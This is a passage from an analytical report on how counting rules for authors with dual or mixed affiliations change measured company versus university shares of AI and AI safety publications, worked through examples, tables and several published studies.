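| Both to the university | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Intern to the university, professor split | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Intern to the university, professor to the company | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Both to the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

A coder who sees only the listed affiliations can get any of the first three results. To get 75%, the coder would need to learn about the internship from a footnote, a CV or a disclosure.

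The right figure depends on whether the study counts main employers (25% if the professor works mostly at the university), payrolls (75%) or places of work. If the professor supervised the project from her university office, a count by place of work gives 50% again, but with the intern counted under the company instead of the professor.

The any-author rule counts this as an industry paper in every row because the employee is an author, while the company-only rule never does because the student is also an author. The majority rule counts it as industry only in the last row. In the third row, the company gets exactly half the credit, so a study needs a rule for ties. If the intern is the first author, lead attribution also counts the paper as industry only in the last row.

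### Equal shares for authors or for organisations

Some studies divide a paper equally among its organisations instead of its authors. If the four authors come from one university and one company, the company gets 50%, however the study codes the intern and the professor. But the company's share then depends on how many universities the paper lists. If the student belonged to a second university, the share would fall to a third, although the same number of people worked for the company.

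Dividing a paper equally among organisations can also give a company far too much credit for a small role. Waltman and van Eck describe a paper with nine authors from one organisation and one from another. Each organisation gets half the paper under this method, but dividing it equally among authors gives them 90% and 10%. Waltman and van Eck admit that nobody can tell from the paper which split is more accurate, but they think it reasonable to assume that the organisation with nine authors did more.

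This matters most when a part-time professor is the only link to a company. If the employee on the four-author paper were replaced by another university student and the intern were coded as a university author, the company's only link to the paper would be the professor, who works there one day a week. The company would still get half the paper under equal shares per organisation. Under equal shares per author it would get an eighth (half of the professor's quarter), which is much closer to any plausible estimate of what it contributed.

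Splitting credit equally among organisations works only if the researcher has merged different names for the same organisation, and Waltman and van Eck warn that doing this for every organisation in a large database can take too long. If a paper has affiliations from Google Brain, DeepMind and Toronto, companies get two thirds of the credit when the names stay separate, but half when the researcher merges the two laboratories into Google.

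A third method counts how often the authors mention each organisation. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) describes a version in which an institution's credit is its number of mentions divided by the number of authors. In its example, a paper has four authors from one institution, two from another and one from a third, so the institutions get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the credit. The example leaves out people with several affiliations for simplicity, but when they are included, the shares add up to more than one. On the four-author paper, the university has three mentions and the company two, so they would get 75% and 50% of the same paper.

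Dividing by the five mentions instead makes the shares add up to 100% and gives the company 40%. But the professor then counts for two fifths of the paper and everyone else for one fifth, only because she listed two employers. Splitting her single share between her two employers avoids this. Waltman and van Eck compare the methods using a five-author example, in which the author with two organisations gets a fifth of the paper, like everyone else, and each of the two organisations gets a tenth.

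### Epoch AI's 30% rule

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses a different kind of rule in its database of AI models. It labels a model "Industry" if the authors belong to private companies, "Academia" if they belong to universities, and a collaboration if at least 30% come from each side. The definition doesn't specify the label when a mixed team has less than 30% on one side, but the natural reading is that the model gets the larger side's label.

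If the four-author paper introduced a model, that model could receive any of the three labels. If the study codes the professor to the university, 25% of the authors come from the company and the model is labeled academic. If it splits her between the university and the company, or codes her only to the company, the company's share rises to 37.5% or 50% and the model is labeled a collaboration. If it codes both the professor and the intern to the company, the university's share falls to 25% and the model is labeled industry.

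With a threshold, a paper's label also depends on team size. One company employee among three authors makes up 33% of the team, which is enough for the paper to count as a collaboration, but one among four makes up only 25%, which is too few. On a large company model paper with seven employees and three university authors, the university share is 30%, exactly at the threshold. If one of those three was really a company intern, the share drops to 20% and the paper no longer counts as a collaboration.

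Epoch's definitions don't cover people with two affiliations. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, gives the same 30% rule and refers to a separate document on academia and industry, so Epoch may have settled the question there. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which charts Epoch's data, describes the labels as based on authors' "primary affiliations". On that reading, the professor counts entirely toward one side. But Epoch's own definition doesn't use the word "primary", and most papers don't indicate which of an author's affiliations is primary.

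It is also unclear how strictly Epoch applies the 30% test. According to the current definitions, the database fills in the label automatically from the list of organisations behind a model. That list doesn't include the number of authors from each organisation, so software couldn't calculate a 30% share from it. The database has a field for authors' names, but it is filled in for only 2,713 of the 3,731 models, while 3,629 have an organisation label. At least 916 models therefore have a label but no recorded authors. Epoch's staff may have counted authors in the original papers. If they did not, a professor's second affiliation could affect the label by adding an organisation to the list, even if she is one of many authors.

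People who reuse Epoch's data add their own rules. Our World in Data merges Epoch's separate categories for collaborations that lean towards industry and those that lean towards academia. In a chart of machine learning models that credits Epoch, the investment firm BOND counts a model as industry only if every organisation involved was a company. Under that rule, the four-author paper would never count as industry, though it sometimes would under the 30% rule.

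These choices probably make little difference to the best-known claim about the largest models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) used an earlier dataset of about 650 notable models and selected the top quarter by computing power relative to other models of their time. Teams with only company researchers produced around 81% of these in 2022, and any other rule for counting mixed teams could only raise that figure. University teams' share fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

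The definition of a notable model may matter more here than the treatment of professors. Under Epoch AI's current criteria, a model can qualify by having over a million monthly users or by costing more than a million dollars to train, and few university models do either. To address this problem, Besiroglu and colleagues removed models that qualified only because of wide use or a notable deployment.

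### Ten papers under every rule

For example, a set of ten papers could consist of four with only university authors, two with only company authors, and four like the paper with the intern and the professor. Each of the last four has an intern as first author and involves one university and one company.

| Industry share of papers | Intern and professor to university | Professor split | Professor to company | Intern and professor to company |
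|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-author rule | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Company-only rule | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fractional, per author | 30% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Fractional, per organisation | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Majority rule | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Lead attribution by first author | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| "Industry" under a 30% rule | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Companies took part in 60% of this field's papers and universities in 80%, so someone could truthfully cite the first figure to argue that companies dominate the field or the second to argue that they don't. The two figures add up to 140% because both include the four mixed papers. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), a comparison of universities, prefers fractional counting largely because of this kind of double counting, which also inflates average citation scores when joint papers attract more citations.

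The any-author and company-only figures are the furthest apart, but neither depends on how the study codes the intern and the professor. Fractional counts per author change gradually as the coding changes. Under the majority rule, lead attribution and the 30% rule, the industry share stays the same until the study recodes the intern, and then it triples. These three rules are risky for papers with ambiguous affiliations, since one intern's choice of affiliation can decide how the whole paper is counted. The 30% rule also puts the four mixed papers in a separate group of collaborations in the two middle columns, which the industry share alone doesn't show.

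A single formula covers most of the table:

industry share = C + w × M

C is the share of papers with only company authors, M is the share of mixed papers, and w is the average fraction of a mixed paper that the rule credits to companies. In the example, C is 20% and M is 40%. The any-author rule sets w to 1, the company-only rule sets it to 0, and every other rule falls between them. Readers can therefore work out the lowest and highest possible figures if a study publishes C and M.

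In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Michael Färber and Lazaros Tampakis separated papers from 2012 onwards into about 72,000 university papers, 3,800 mixed papers and 1,500 company papers. The results of Houssard, and of Bosten and Kleinberg, allow the same calculation.

| Papers | Company-only | Mixed | Any-author | If companies get half of each mixed paper |
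|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI journals and conferences (Färber and Tampakis) | 1.9% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| AI papers with public code (Houssard) | 5.1% | 15.5% | 20.6% | 12.9% |
| NLP papers (Bosten and Kleinberg) | 2.7% | 25.0% | 27.7% | 15.2% |

Companies have a small share of papers in AI journals and conferences as a whole under any counting rule. Among NLP papers, the share with at least one company author is ten times the share with only company authors, so readers can learn very little from an industry share unless they know the counting rule.

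Färber and Tampakis also checked whether people with two affiliations affected their groups. They found only 18 papers with such an author, all of which would have counted as mixed anyway because of their other authors. The dual affiliations they found therefore didn't affect their groups, but 18 is suspiciously low. Liang and colleagues found over a thousand papers with such a person as first or last author in a slightly later copy of the same database. More than half the authors in Färber and Tampakis' data had no affiliation at all, so the data was probably missing many second affiliations too.

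The mixed group can also contain papers without a company author. *Who should I Collaborate with?* (2023), a study of NLP research, classes a paper as "industry" if all its authors work for companies and as "academia" if they all work for universities or colleges. Its "hybrid" group includes papers with both kinds of author, but also papers with authors from places such as think tanks, government agencies and national laboratories. Adding the hybrid and industry groups together would therefore overstate how many papers had a company author.

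### One hundred papers from EMNLP 2022

Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) published results under two rules in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, so readers can compare the rules' effects on real papers. They examined how far NLP research depends on datasets, models and earlier results from companies. They read by hand 100 papers drawn at random from the 829 in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2022, a leading NLP conference.

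The main analysis counted a paper as industry if it had at least one company author. Aitken and colleagues reasoned that a team with one company member could probably use that company's resources. This is fair for a full-time employee, but less so for a professor who lists her company out of habit. Under this rule, 44 papers were industry, 50 were academic (including government institutes) and 6 were non-profit. An appendix repeats the analysis but labels each paper by the affiliation of most of its authors. This reduces the industry group to 23, so nearly half of the original industry papers did not have a majority of company authors.

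Aitken and colleagues describe the differences between the two sets of results as minor, which is reasonable for their main finding, because NLP papers rely heavily on work from companies under both rules. In the main analysis, companies had a part in most of the cited datasets, pre-trained models and earlier best results that dated from 2022. The majority rule gives a weaker version of the same pattern, even though the appendix compares cited works labelled by majority with a field-wide baseline that uses the any-author rule. A majority-rule baseline would have been lower, and the reliance on companies would have stood out more.

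The comparison of what companies and universities publish changes much more:

| Type of paper | Academic, any-author | Industry, any-author | Academic, majority | Industry, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 50 | 44 | 72 | 23 |
| Claims the best result so far on a benchmark | 18 | 16 | 29 | 5 |
| New dataset | 10 | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| New pre-trained model | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability and analysis | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
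| Share with public code | 94% | 75% | 86% | 78% |

According to the main text, academia and industry published nearly equal numbers of papers claiming a best result. Under the majority rule, academic papers lead by 29 to 5. The order reverses for new datasets and for new pre-trained models. Among the ten papers with the largest relative improvements over earlier results, industry leads academia by seven to two under the first rule and by five to four under the second. Three of those ten introduced new pre-trained models. Aitken and colleagues say that none of the three came from academia, but two did under the majority rule.

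Some of these reversals happen only because the industry group is smaller. Industry papers were still about twice as likely to introduce a new dataset, with 10 of 23 doing so (43%) compared with 22% of academic papers. For best-result claims, however, the rates themselves changed. They were 36% in both groups under the any-author rule, but 40% for academic papers and 22% for industry papers under the majority rule. These numbers are small, but the apparent equality between the sectors depended on counting mixed papers as industry.

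The gap in sharing code also narrows, from 19 percentage points to 8. Besiroglu and colleagues used each paper's company fraction in a statistical model of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new machine learning models, so they didn't have to choose between two groups. They estimate that the odds of releasing code are about 22% as high for a paper with only company authors as for one with only university authors. This approach uses more of the information on a title page, but the result still depends on how a study codes authors with ambiguous affiliations. About 81% of the purely academic teams released their code. Starting from that rate, the model predicts a 75% chance that the four-author paper's code is released if the study codes the intern and the professor to the university, and 58% if it codes both to the company.

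#### The comparison with 24%

Aitken and colleagues write that the 44% is up from 24% over 2019–2021, in line with the trend Abdalla and colleagues found with their automatic count. Both figures use the any-author rule, but the automatic count included only the 100 large firms on its list, while Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit institution that mainly serves private interests. A start-up's paper could therefore count as industry in 2022 when a similar paper would not have in 2021.

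The samples differ as well. The 44% comes from 100 papers at one conference, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 35% to 54%. Aitken and colleagues don't say which venues the 24% covers. It can't be the whole ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, because industry's share there was only 13.3% in 2022 by the automatic count, after several years of growth. It may be EMNLP, the same conference, but the methods would still differ. Company involvement may well have risen between 2021 and 2022, but the 20-point difference is a poor estimate of how much. Applying one definition to EMNLP papers from both periods would give a better one.

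The same mismatch affects the headline claim that papers cite industry work at least three times as often as expected. The expected rate of 13.3% comes from the list of large firms, while Aitken and colleagues labelled the cited works using their broader definition. If half of the important citations go to industry work, that share is nearly four times 13.3%, but less than twice the 27.7% that Bosten and Kleinberg found by recognising many more companies.

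### When the rule changes a ranking or a trend

Under the formula C + w × M, an organisation with both more papers of its own and more papers in total than another stays ahead for every value of w, as long as the same w applies to both. The order can change when one mostly works alone and the other mostly collaborates. Suppose company A publishes five papers by itself and company B publishes ten with universities. B leads ten to five under the any-author rule, and A leads five to zero under the company-only rule. Under fractional counting, they tie if B supplies half the authors on its joint papers. If B supplies a tenth of them, because it usually hosts one intern or employs one professor part time, A leads five to one.

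In the AAAI and IJCAI data, Microsoft Research Asia has 612 mixed papers and Alibaba has 544. The company-only rule would credit neither company with any of these papers.

If the company-only share and the any-author share both rise, the industry share rises for any fixed w. If only one of them rises, whether the industry share rises depends on the rule. In Hagendorff and Meding's results for 2015 to 2019, for example, nearly all the growth was in mixed papers, so industry's share rose under the any-author rule and stayed almost flat under the company-only rule. "Companies are working more with universities" fits those figures better than "industry is taking over", though both descriptions are possible.

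Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) says that nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry, up from 60% in 2023. If the index puts collaborations in a separate category, as BOND does, some of the remaining 40% in 2023 also had company authors. The share of models with any company author would then have started above 60% and risen less, though companies would still have led in both years.

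Changes in w over time can also complicate fractional counting. If companies take part in more papers but supply a smaller share of the authors on each, the any-author share can rise while the fractional share falls.

Growth in team size alone can raise the any-author share. Suppose 10% of all authors work for companies and authors team up at random. If teams grow from two authors to four, the share of papers with at least one company author rises from 19% to 34%. The company-only share falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the fractional share stays at 10%. A study could therefore report rapid growth, near-disappearance or no change, depending only on its counting rule.

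Authors don't choose collaborators at random, which weakens the effect of team size. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found far fewer mixed papers than random mixing would produce. If people wrote only with colleagues from their own sector, team size would make no difference. But it could still explain part of the rise from 22% to 38% in the count by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. If the average team had grown from three authors to five between 2000 and 2020, that growth alone would have raised the share from 22% to about 34% under random mixing. Researchers can check for the effect by calculating the any-author share separately for papers with two authors, three authors and so on. If the share rises within each group, larger teams can't be the whole explanation.

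## Who publishes AI safety research under different rules

AI safety is a small field, so which organisation appears to lead it can depend on a few dozen papers. For the same set of papers, a fellowship programme can rank first under one counting rule and a company first under another. Studies also define safety differently and compare different organisations, and readers can easily mistake the effect of those choices for the effect of a counting rule.

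### Safety papers at three conferences

A public dataset from 2026 covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, except for NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Three quarters of these are from 2025 and 2026. The largest group, with 657 papers, is interpretability, which studies how models work internally. The total excludes papers on fairness and on whether models' answers are true, which have separate classes.

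To find the organisations behind the safety papers, the dataset's creators then searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model checked each match and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

Under this form of lead attribution, MATS has 48 papers, Mila has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. If a paper instead counts for every organisation its authors list, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. Lead attribution therefore gives DeepMind about 65 fewer papers.

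The dataset's builders held companies to a stricter standard than other organisations when deciding who led a paper. They credit a company only if its own authors led the work, so one DeepMind researcher among university authors is not enough. MATS is credited even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. The builders were deliberately lax with non-corporate organisations, and they acknowledge crediting Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

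Suppose two students write a paper with a senior researcher who advises them and is the last author. The paper may be credited to Mila if she works there, but it isn't credited to DeepMind if she does the same work as a DeepMind employee.

The lax rule is reasonable for MATS because fellows don't always list the programme as an affiliation. The rule is harder to defend for Mila, whose members can list it as an affiliation just as company staff list their employer.

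The order of the top three is weak evidence about who leads safety research, because small changes in attribution could alter it. If DeepMind researchers actually led seven of the 65 papers that lead attribution removed from its count, DeepMind would come first with at least 49. Applying the strict standard to every organization could also put DeepMind first. It would stay at 42, and would lead if MATS lost at least seven papers and Mila at least five.

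### How much of the conference total the three companies account for

The any-affiliation figures for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 232, but some papers may have authors from two of the companies and so be counted twice. The three companies therefore appear on at most 232 of the 2,328 papers, about 10%. The minimum is 107, or 4.6%, which would require every OpenAI and Anthropic paper to have a DeepMind author.

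The dataset's builders estimate that their search missed around 10% of organisations' affiliations. If it missed company affiliations at that rate, the ceiling would rise from 232 papers to about 258, or 11% of the total. If it missed a fifth of them, the ceiling would be about 12%. Company affiliations may be easier to find than most, since an author's employer is usually on the first page, while a thank-you to a mentor can be deep in an appendix.

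The 10% covers only three companies, so it is not industry's share of safety papers. Researchers at Microsoft, Alibaba or a small start-up may have written many of the others. Of the roughly 2,300 papers with full text available, only about 600 had a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on the list. The link can also be a grant. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety research, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and a professor with one of its grants may have no other tie to a safety organisation.

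The list also covers a shrinking share of the field. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to an organisation on the list, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. So when the dataset's builders write that industry labs dominate the any-affiliation ranking, they are comparing the labs only with other listed organisations. Most of the field's recent growth came from researchers with no link to any listed organisation.

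The dataset of conference papers leaves out much of what companies and safety non-profits publish, such as reports, blog posts and preprints that were never submitted to a conference. For example, it contains only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developer. Adding these publications could raise the companies' share, but it could also raise the shares of MATS and the non-profits.

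### Five companies against six universities

Strauss and colleagues compared sectors more directly. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Their definition is broader than the one used for the conference dataset, and includes privacy, bias and the risks of products already in use.

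| Generative AI research, 2020 to March 2025 | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole counts | 795 | 383 | 32.5% |
| Safety papers, fractional counts | 438 | 255 | 36.8% |
| All papers, whole counts | 6,899 | 2,540 | 26.9% |
| All papers, fractional counts | 3,578 | 1,527 | 29.9% |
| Citations to all papers, fractional counts | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60.3% |

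(The whole counts for all papers add the safety papers back in, because the published row for "all generative AI" leaves them out.)

Fractional counting raises the companies' share of safety papers here by more than four percentage points, although it usually lowers companies' totals more than universities'. The share rises because the comparison excludes any credit that goes to authors outside the eleven institutions.

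Suppose one paper has two authors from Stanford and two from Toronto, and another has four authors from OpenAI. Whole counts give each sector one paper, so the companies' share is 50%. Fractional counts give Stanford half a paper and OpenAI a whole one. Toronto's half is counted for neither sector, although it is university work, so the companies' share rises to 67%.

The real totals show the same effect. Universities kept an average of 55% of the credit for their safety papers, and companies kept 67% of theirs. The university researchers in Strauss and colleagues' comparison seem to have written with people from institutions outside it more often than the company researchers did. If most of those outside co-authors worked at other universities, fractional counting has overstated the companies' share relative to universities as a whole.

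The rule of one affiliation per author probably favours the companies as well, because any of the eleven institutions takes priority over all others. Joelle Pineau would count entirely for Meta on a paper that listed both Facebook and McGill, because McGill isn't one of the six universities. The rule can also favour the universities, when a Stanford professor has a post at a company outside the five. But the five companies employ many of the field's part-time professors, and the six universities are a small fraction of the places those professors come from.

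Reclassifying a small number of people with two affiliations would be enough to reverse the increase. If about 30 papers' worth of the companies' credit, roughly one eighth of it, belonged instead to the six universities, the fractional share would fall back to 32.5%. The published totals don't show how much of the companies' credit came from people with two affiliations.

### What happened to the joint papers

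Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies they studied and universities. This is odd, since about a quarter of the papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's study of language research had both industry and non-industry authors. The way Strauss and colleagues built their data may explain some of the difference.

Strauss and colleagues write in their appendix that they kept each distinct pair of paper and institution. If they applied this rule literally, a paper by Google and Stanford authors would produce two records, one in each group. But the group totals of 795 and 383 add up to 1,178, the number they give for safety papers. Either the 1,178 are records and there were fewer separate papers, or each joint paper was counted in only one group.

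Their clean-up could have accidentally assigned joint papers to a single sector. They added papers from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites to those from OpenAlex, assigned each added paper to the company whose website listed it, and then removed duplicate titles. If OpenAlex listed a paper under Stanford and OpenAI's website listed the same paper, keeping one record per title would have deleted either the Stanford or the OpenAI affiliation.

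The treatment of joint papers affects the companies' share under the any-author rule. For example, if 100 safety papers had authors from both groups:

- If both groups counted them, there were 1,078 separate papers, and the 383 company papers were 35.5% of them.
- If all 100 went to the universities, 483 of 1,178 papers had a company author, or 41%.
- If all 100 went to the companies, the share was 32.5%.

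The one-affiliation rule would also miss some joint papers. If a paper's only link between the groups is a professor who lists both Berkeley and Google, she counts for one of them and the paper isn't counted as joint. Other joint papers are missed because the groups include only five companies and six universities. A paper by Google and Toronto authors, for example, isn't counted because Toronto isn't one of the six.

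The fractional totals suggest that the companies worked with outsiders, since about a third of the credit for their 383 safety papers went to authors elsewhere. It is therefore safer to say that these eleven institutions co-authored little with each other than to say that companies work alone.

The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, points to public replication code. Readers could run the code to count the titles with records in both groups, which would show how the joint papers entered the totals.

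### Citations make a stronger case than papers

Strauss and colleagues split citations by authorship and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations to their safety research than any of the six universities. But only Google DeepMind had more safety papers than every university.

The pattern is similar for generative AI as a whole, where the companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Google received more than half of the companies' citations. Without Google, the other four companies' share of citations would be 39%.

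Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' lead remained after accounting for each paper's topic. In their model, a company paper had around a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with no more than about 2% for a university paper.

A few papers can change these totals substantially. OpenAI had the equivalent of 64 papers, which averaged 278 citations each, while the universities' papers averaged 22. The data lack about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which Strauss and colleagues credit entirely to OpenAI. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total from about 17,700 to about 30,700, so the omission makes the companies' lead look smaller than it was.

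Citations are evidence of influence, but they can exaggerate a company's contribution to safety. Researchers who use a company's model often cite the paper that introduced it, even when their own work is unrelated to safety. Yue also found that papers with company affiliations drew a disproportionate share of their extra citations from other company papers.

The AI Disclosures Project concludes in its summary that companies increasingly set the research agenda, though a footnote limits this claim to applied work. The citation figures support that conclusion fairly well, but not the broader statement by Strauss and colleagues in the full paper that corporations carry out the "vast preponderance of AI research today". In their data, just six universities produced more than twice as many papers as the five companies, even after adjusting for authorship.

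Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2026 with the same sample sizes. In the abstract, they still warn about the growing concentration of AI research in frontier companies.

### A much wider definition of safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts far more papers as safety research. Its percentages imply about 56,000 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024, compared with 585 safety papers in the conference dataset for the same years.

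In *Still a drop in the bucket*, a post about an earlier edition of the data, ETO calls its definition very broad. It tried to include anything commonly linked to the safety or security of AI. It trained a machine learning model to find these articles and warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant ones.

ETO uses the any-author rule and gives a joint article to every organisation involved. Eight organisations appear in both its list of the ten largest publishers of safety articles and its list for highly cited ones:

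| Organisation | Safety articles | Average citations | Total citations, approximate | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 58,000 | 126 |
| Tsinghua | 588 | 56.5 | 33,000 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 25,000 | 83 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 33,000 | 86 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 32,000 | 93 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 35,000 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 72,000 | 119 |
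| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 33,000 | 86 |

(The totals come from multiplying articles by average citations.)

Universities and a state academy published the most articles, but Google has the most citations. Strauss and colleagues, who used a different definition of safety and a different counting rule, also found more citations to Google's safety research than to any university's. But in ETO's figures, Google is the only company with such a lead. Microsoft has about as many citations as Stanford or MIT, and Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon each have a larger number of highly cited articles than Google.

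The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data have 1,787 between them, counting joint articles more than once, which is at most about 3% of the total. Some articles have no information about where their authors work, so the companies' real share could be higher. A broad definition also changes which companies seem important. The list includes Robert Bosch, an engineering firm, with 93 articles, and ends with Baidu at 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it.

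ETO's ranking for 2018 to 2023 put Google first for safety articles published, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In its ranking for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon has almost 300 more articles than Google. Replacing 2018 with 2024 could produce this change only if Carnegie Mellon's output had grown enormously relative to Google's. A change in the affiliation records or in how the model identifies safety articles seems more likely. If ETO credited every author's organisation in both rankings, the counting rule was not the cause.

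### Counts that begin with the companies

Some studies include only company research, so they can't show whether companies or universities lead. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined which safety problems the leading companies were working on and which they might neglect. They found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024.

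The study counted a paper in full if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation, and otherwise left it out. A paper with a DeepMind intern as first author and nine university co-authors would therefore count if the intern listed DeepMind. A paper with a university student as first author and nine DeepMind co-authors would count only if DeepMind put it on its website.

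This is a sensible rule for studying what companies choose to work on. Delaney and colleagues found that 31 of the 80 papers were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and none were about controlling untrusted AI systems. But every paper is company research by definition, so they can't be used to measure industry's share of the field.

Delaney and colleagues' total also depends on which parts of a company they counted. They left out Google Brain until April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind, while Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind throughout. Strauss and colleagues also used a broader definition of safety, a longer period and two more companies, so the difference between their 383 company papers and Delaney and colleagues' 80 has several causes.

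The two studies aren't fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues reused the records that Delaney and colleagues collected on OpenAI and Anthropic. As a result, some papers may have been included in the comparison with universities because a company had posted them on its website.

A later count estimated how much of each company's published research was about safety, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication list. A language model judged from the titles alone which were about safety. The safety share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, though the estimates are uncertain. Each item, including joint work, counted for the company whose website it was on.

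The apparent decline at Anthropic is doubtful because the count left out the company's separate alignment site, where many of its safety posts appear. The comparison between companies is also weak. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. All three companies can also keep research on improving their best models private, which raises their safety shares. Even a perfect count would measure the share of a company's published work that is about safety, not the share of safety research that comes from companies.

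### Changing one choice at a time

Putting ETO's figures next to those of Strauss and colleagues changes the definition, the institutions and the counting rule all at once. The published numbers allow some comparisons in which only one of these changes:

| What changes | What stays the same | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole to fractional counts | Safety papers from the same eleven institutions | 32.5% to 36.8% |
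| Safety papers to all generative AI papers | Fractional counts, same institutions | 36.8% to 29.9% |
| Papers to citations | All generative AI research, fractional counts, same institutions | 29.9% to 60.3% |
| Which organisations are in the comparison | ETO's safety articles, any-author rule | 18% to 48% |

The first three rows come from Strauss and colleagues. Changing the counting rule made the smallest difference, about four points. The second row roughly approximates the effect of widening the definition of safety until it covers everything, which lowered the companies' share by about seven points.

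The definition also affects citation comparisons. In the same data, university research on ethics and bias was far more prominent than company research, while the companies' lead came mainly from alignment and from testing and evaluation. A study that leaves out ethics and bias will tend to make companies look stronger. It would be useful to recalculate the share of safety papers with each of these categories removed in turn.

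The last row uses ETO's counts for individual organisations. ETO lists four of Strauss and colleagues' universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) and three of their companies (Google, Microsoft and Meta). Together the universities have 1,955 articles and the companies have 813, so the companies' share is 29%. That share falls to 18% if the comparison also includes the other four non-company organisations in ETO's top ten. With only the four universities but all ten companies on ETO's company list, the share is 48%.

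These three figures leave out most of the field and count some joint articles more than once, so none of them is the real industry share. They show that someone could get almost any answer between a fifth and a half without changing any labels or counting rules. A study with a fixed list of institutions can compare those institutions, but its percentage shouldn't stand for the whole field.

The effect of how people with two affiliations are coded is harder to isolate, because no study of safety research has published totals under more than one coding method. Switching from lead attribution to any-author counting can greatly increase an individual organisation's total. In the conference dataset, it raises DeepMind's from 42 to 107.

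### Which claims of dominance survive

Companies did not write most safety papers in either of the studies that compare them with universities. In the data of Strauss and colleagues, companies would reach half of the fractional total only if they received about 92 papers' worth of the universities' credit, or a fifth of it. In the US payroll data, 11.5% of AI researchers at universities had a salaried second job outside academia in 2017–2021. If a similar share of the university authors in the Strauss data had such jobs, giving companies all the credit for their work would still not bring companies to half, unless those authors wrote far more than their colleagues.

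The claim that leading companies produce the most influential safety research is better supported. Google's safety research has more citations than that of any university compared, under both fractional counts and the any-author rule and with two very different definitions of safety. Anthropic and OpenAI rank above Google in Strauss and colleagues' data, but neither company is on ETO's published lists, so the claim about them rests on that one study. The uncertain treatment of joint papers could change the size of a large citation lead but is unlikely to explain it.

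Google has more papers than any other company in all three datasets. Strauss and colleagues also rank it above every university, as did ETO's earlier edition, but ETO's later edition ranks six universities and research organisations above it.

Rankings of safety organisations depend the most on the counting rule. MATS ranks first by lead attribution, partly because companies had to meet a stricter standard, while DeepMind ranks first when any affiliation counts, partly because an organisation needs only one co-author to be credited with a whole paper.

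A claim about industry as a whole would require knowing what share of safety papers have an author from any company. The conference dataset could provide this if somebody coded every author's affiliation, including authors at companies with no safety team. For now, it gives an upper limit for only three companies.

| Claim | Source | Measure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading AI companies take part in most safety research | Conference dataset | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Any-author | No: at most 10% |
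| MATS leads more safety papers than any company | Conference dataset | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Lead attribution, stricter for companies | 48 to DeepMind's 42, but the order could reverse under one standard |
| Companies write more safety papers than universities | Strauss and colleagues | Papers from eleven institutions | Whole and fractional counts | No: 32.5% and 36.8% |
| Leading companies have the most cited safety research | Strauss and colleagues | Citations | Fractional | Yes: three companies are each ahead of all six universities |
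| Google has the most cited safety research | ETO | Total citations | Any-author | Yes, among the eight organisations compared |
| Companies publish the most safety articles | ETO | Articles, very broad definition | Any-author | No: Carnegie Mellon has 646 and Google has 363 |
| Company safety research focuses on a few problems | Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies | Company website or first author | Yes: 50 of 80 papers are on human feedback or interpretability |

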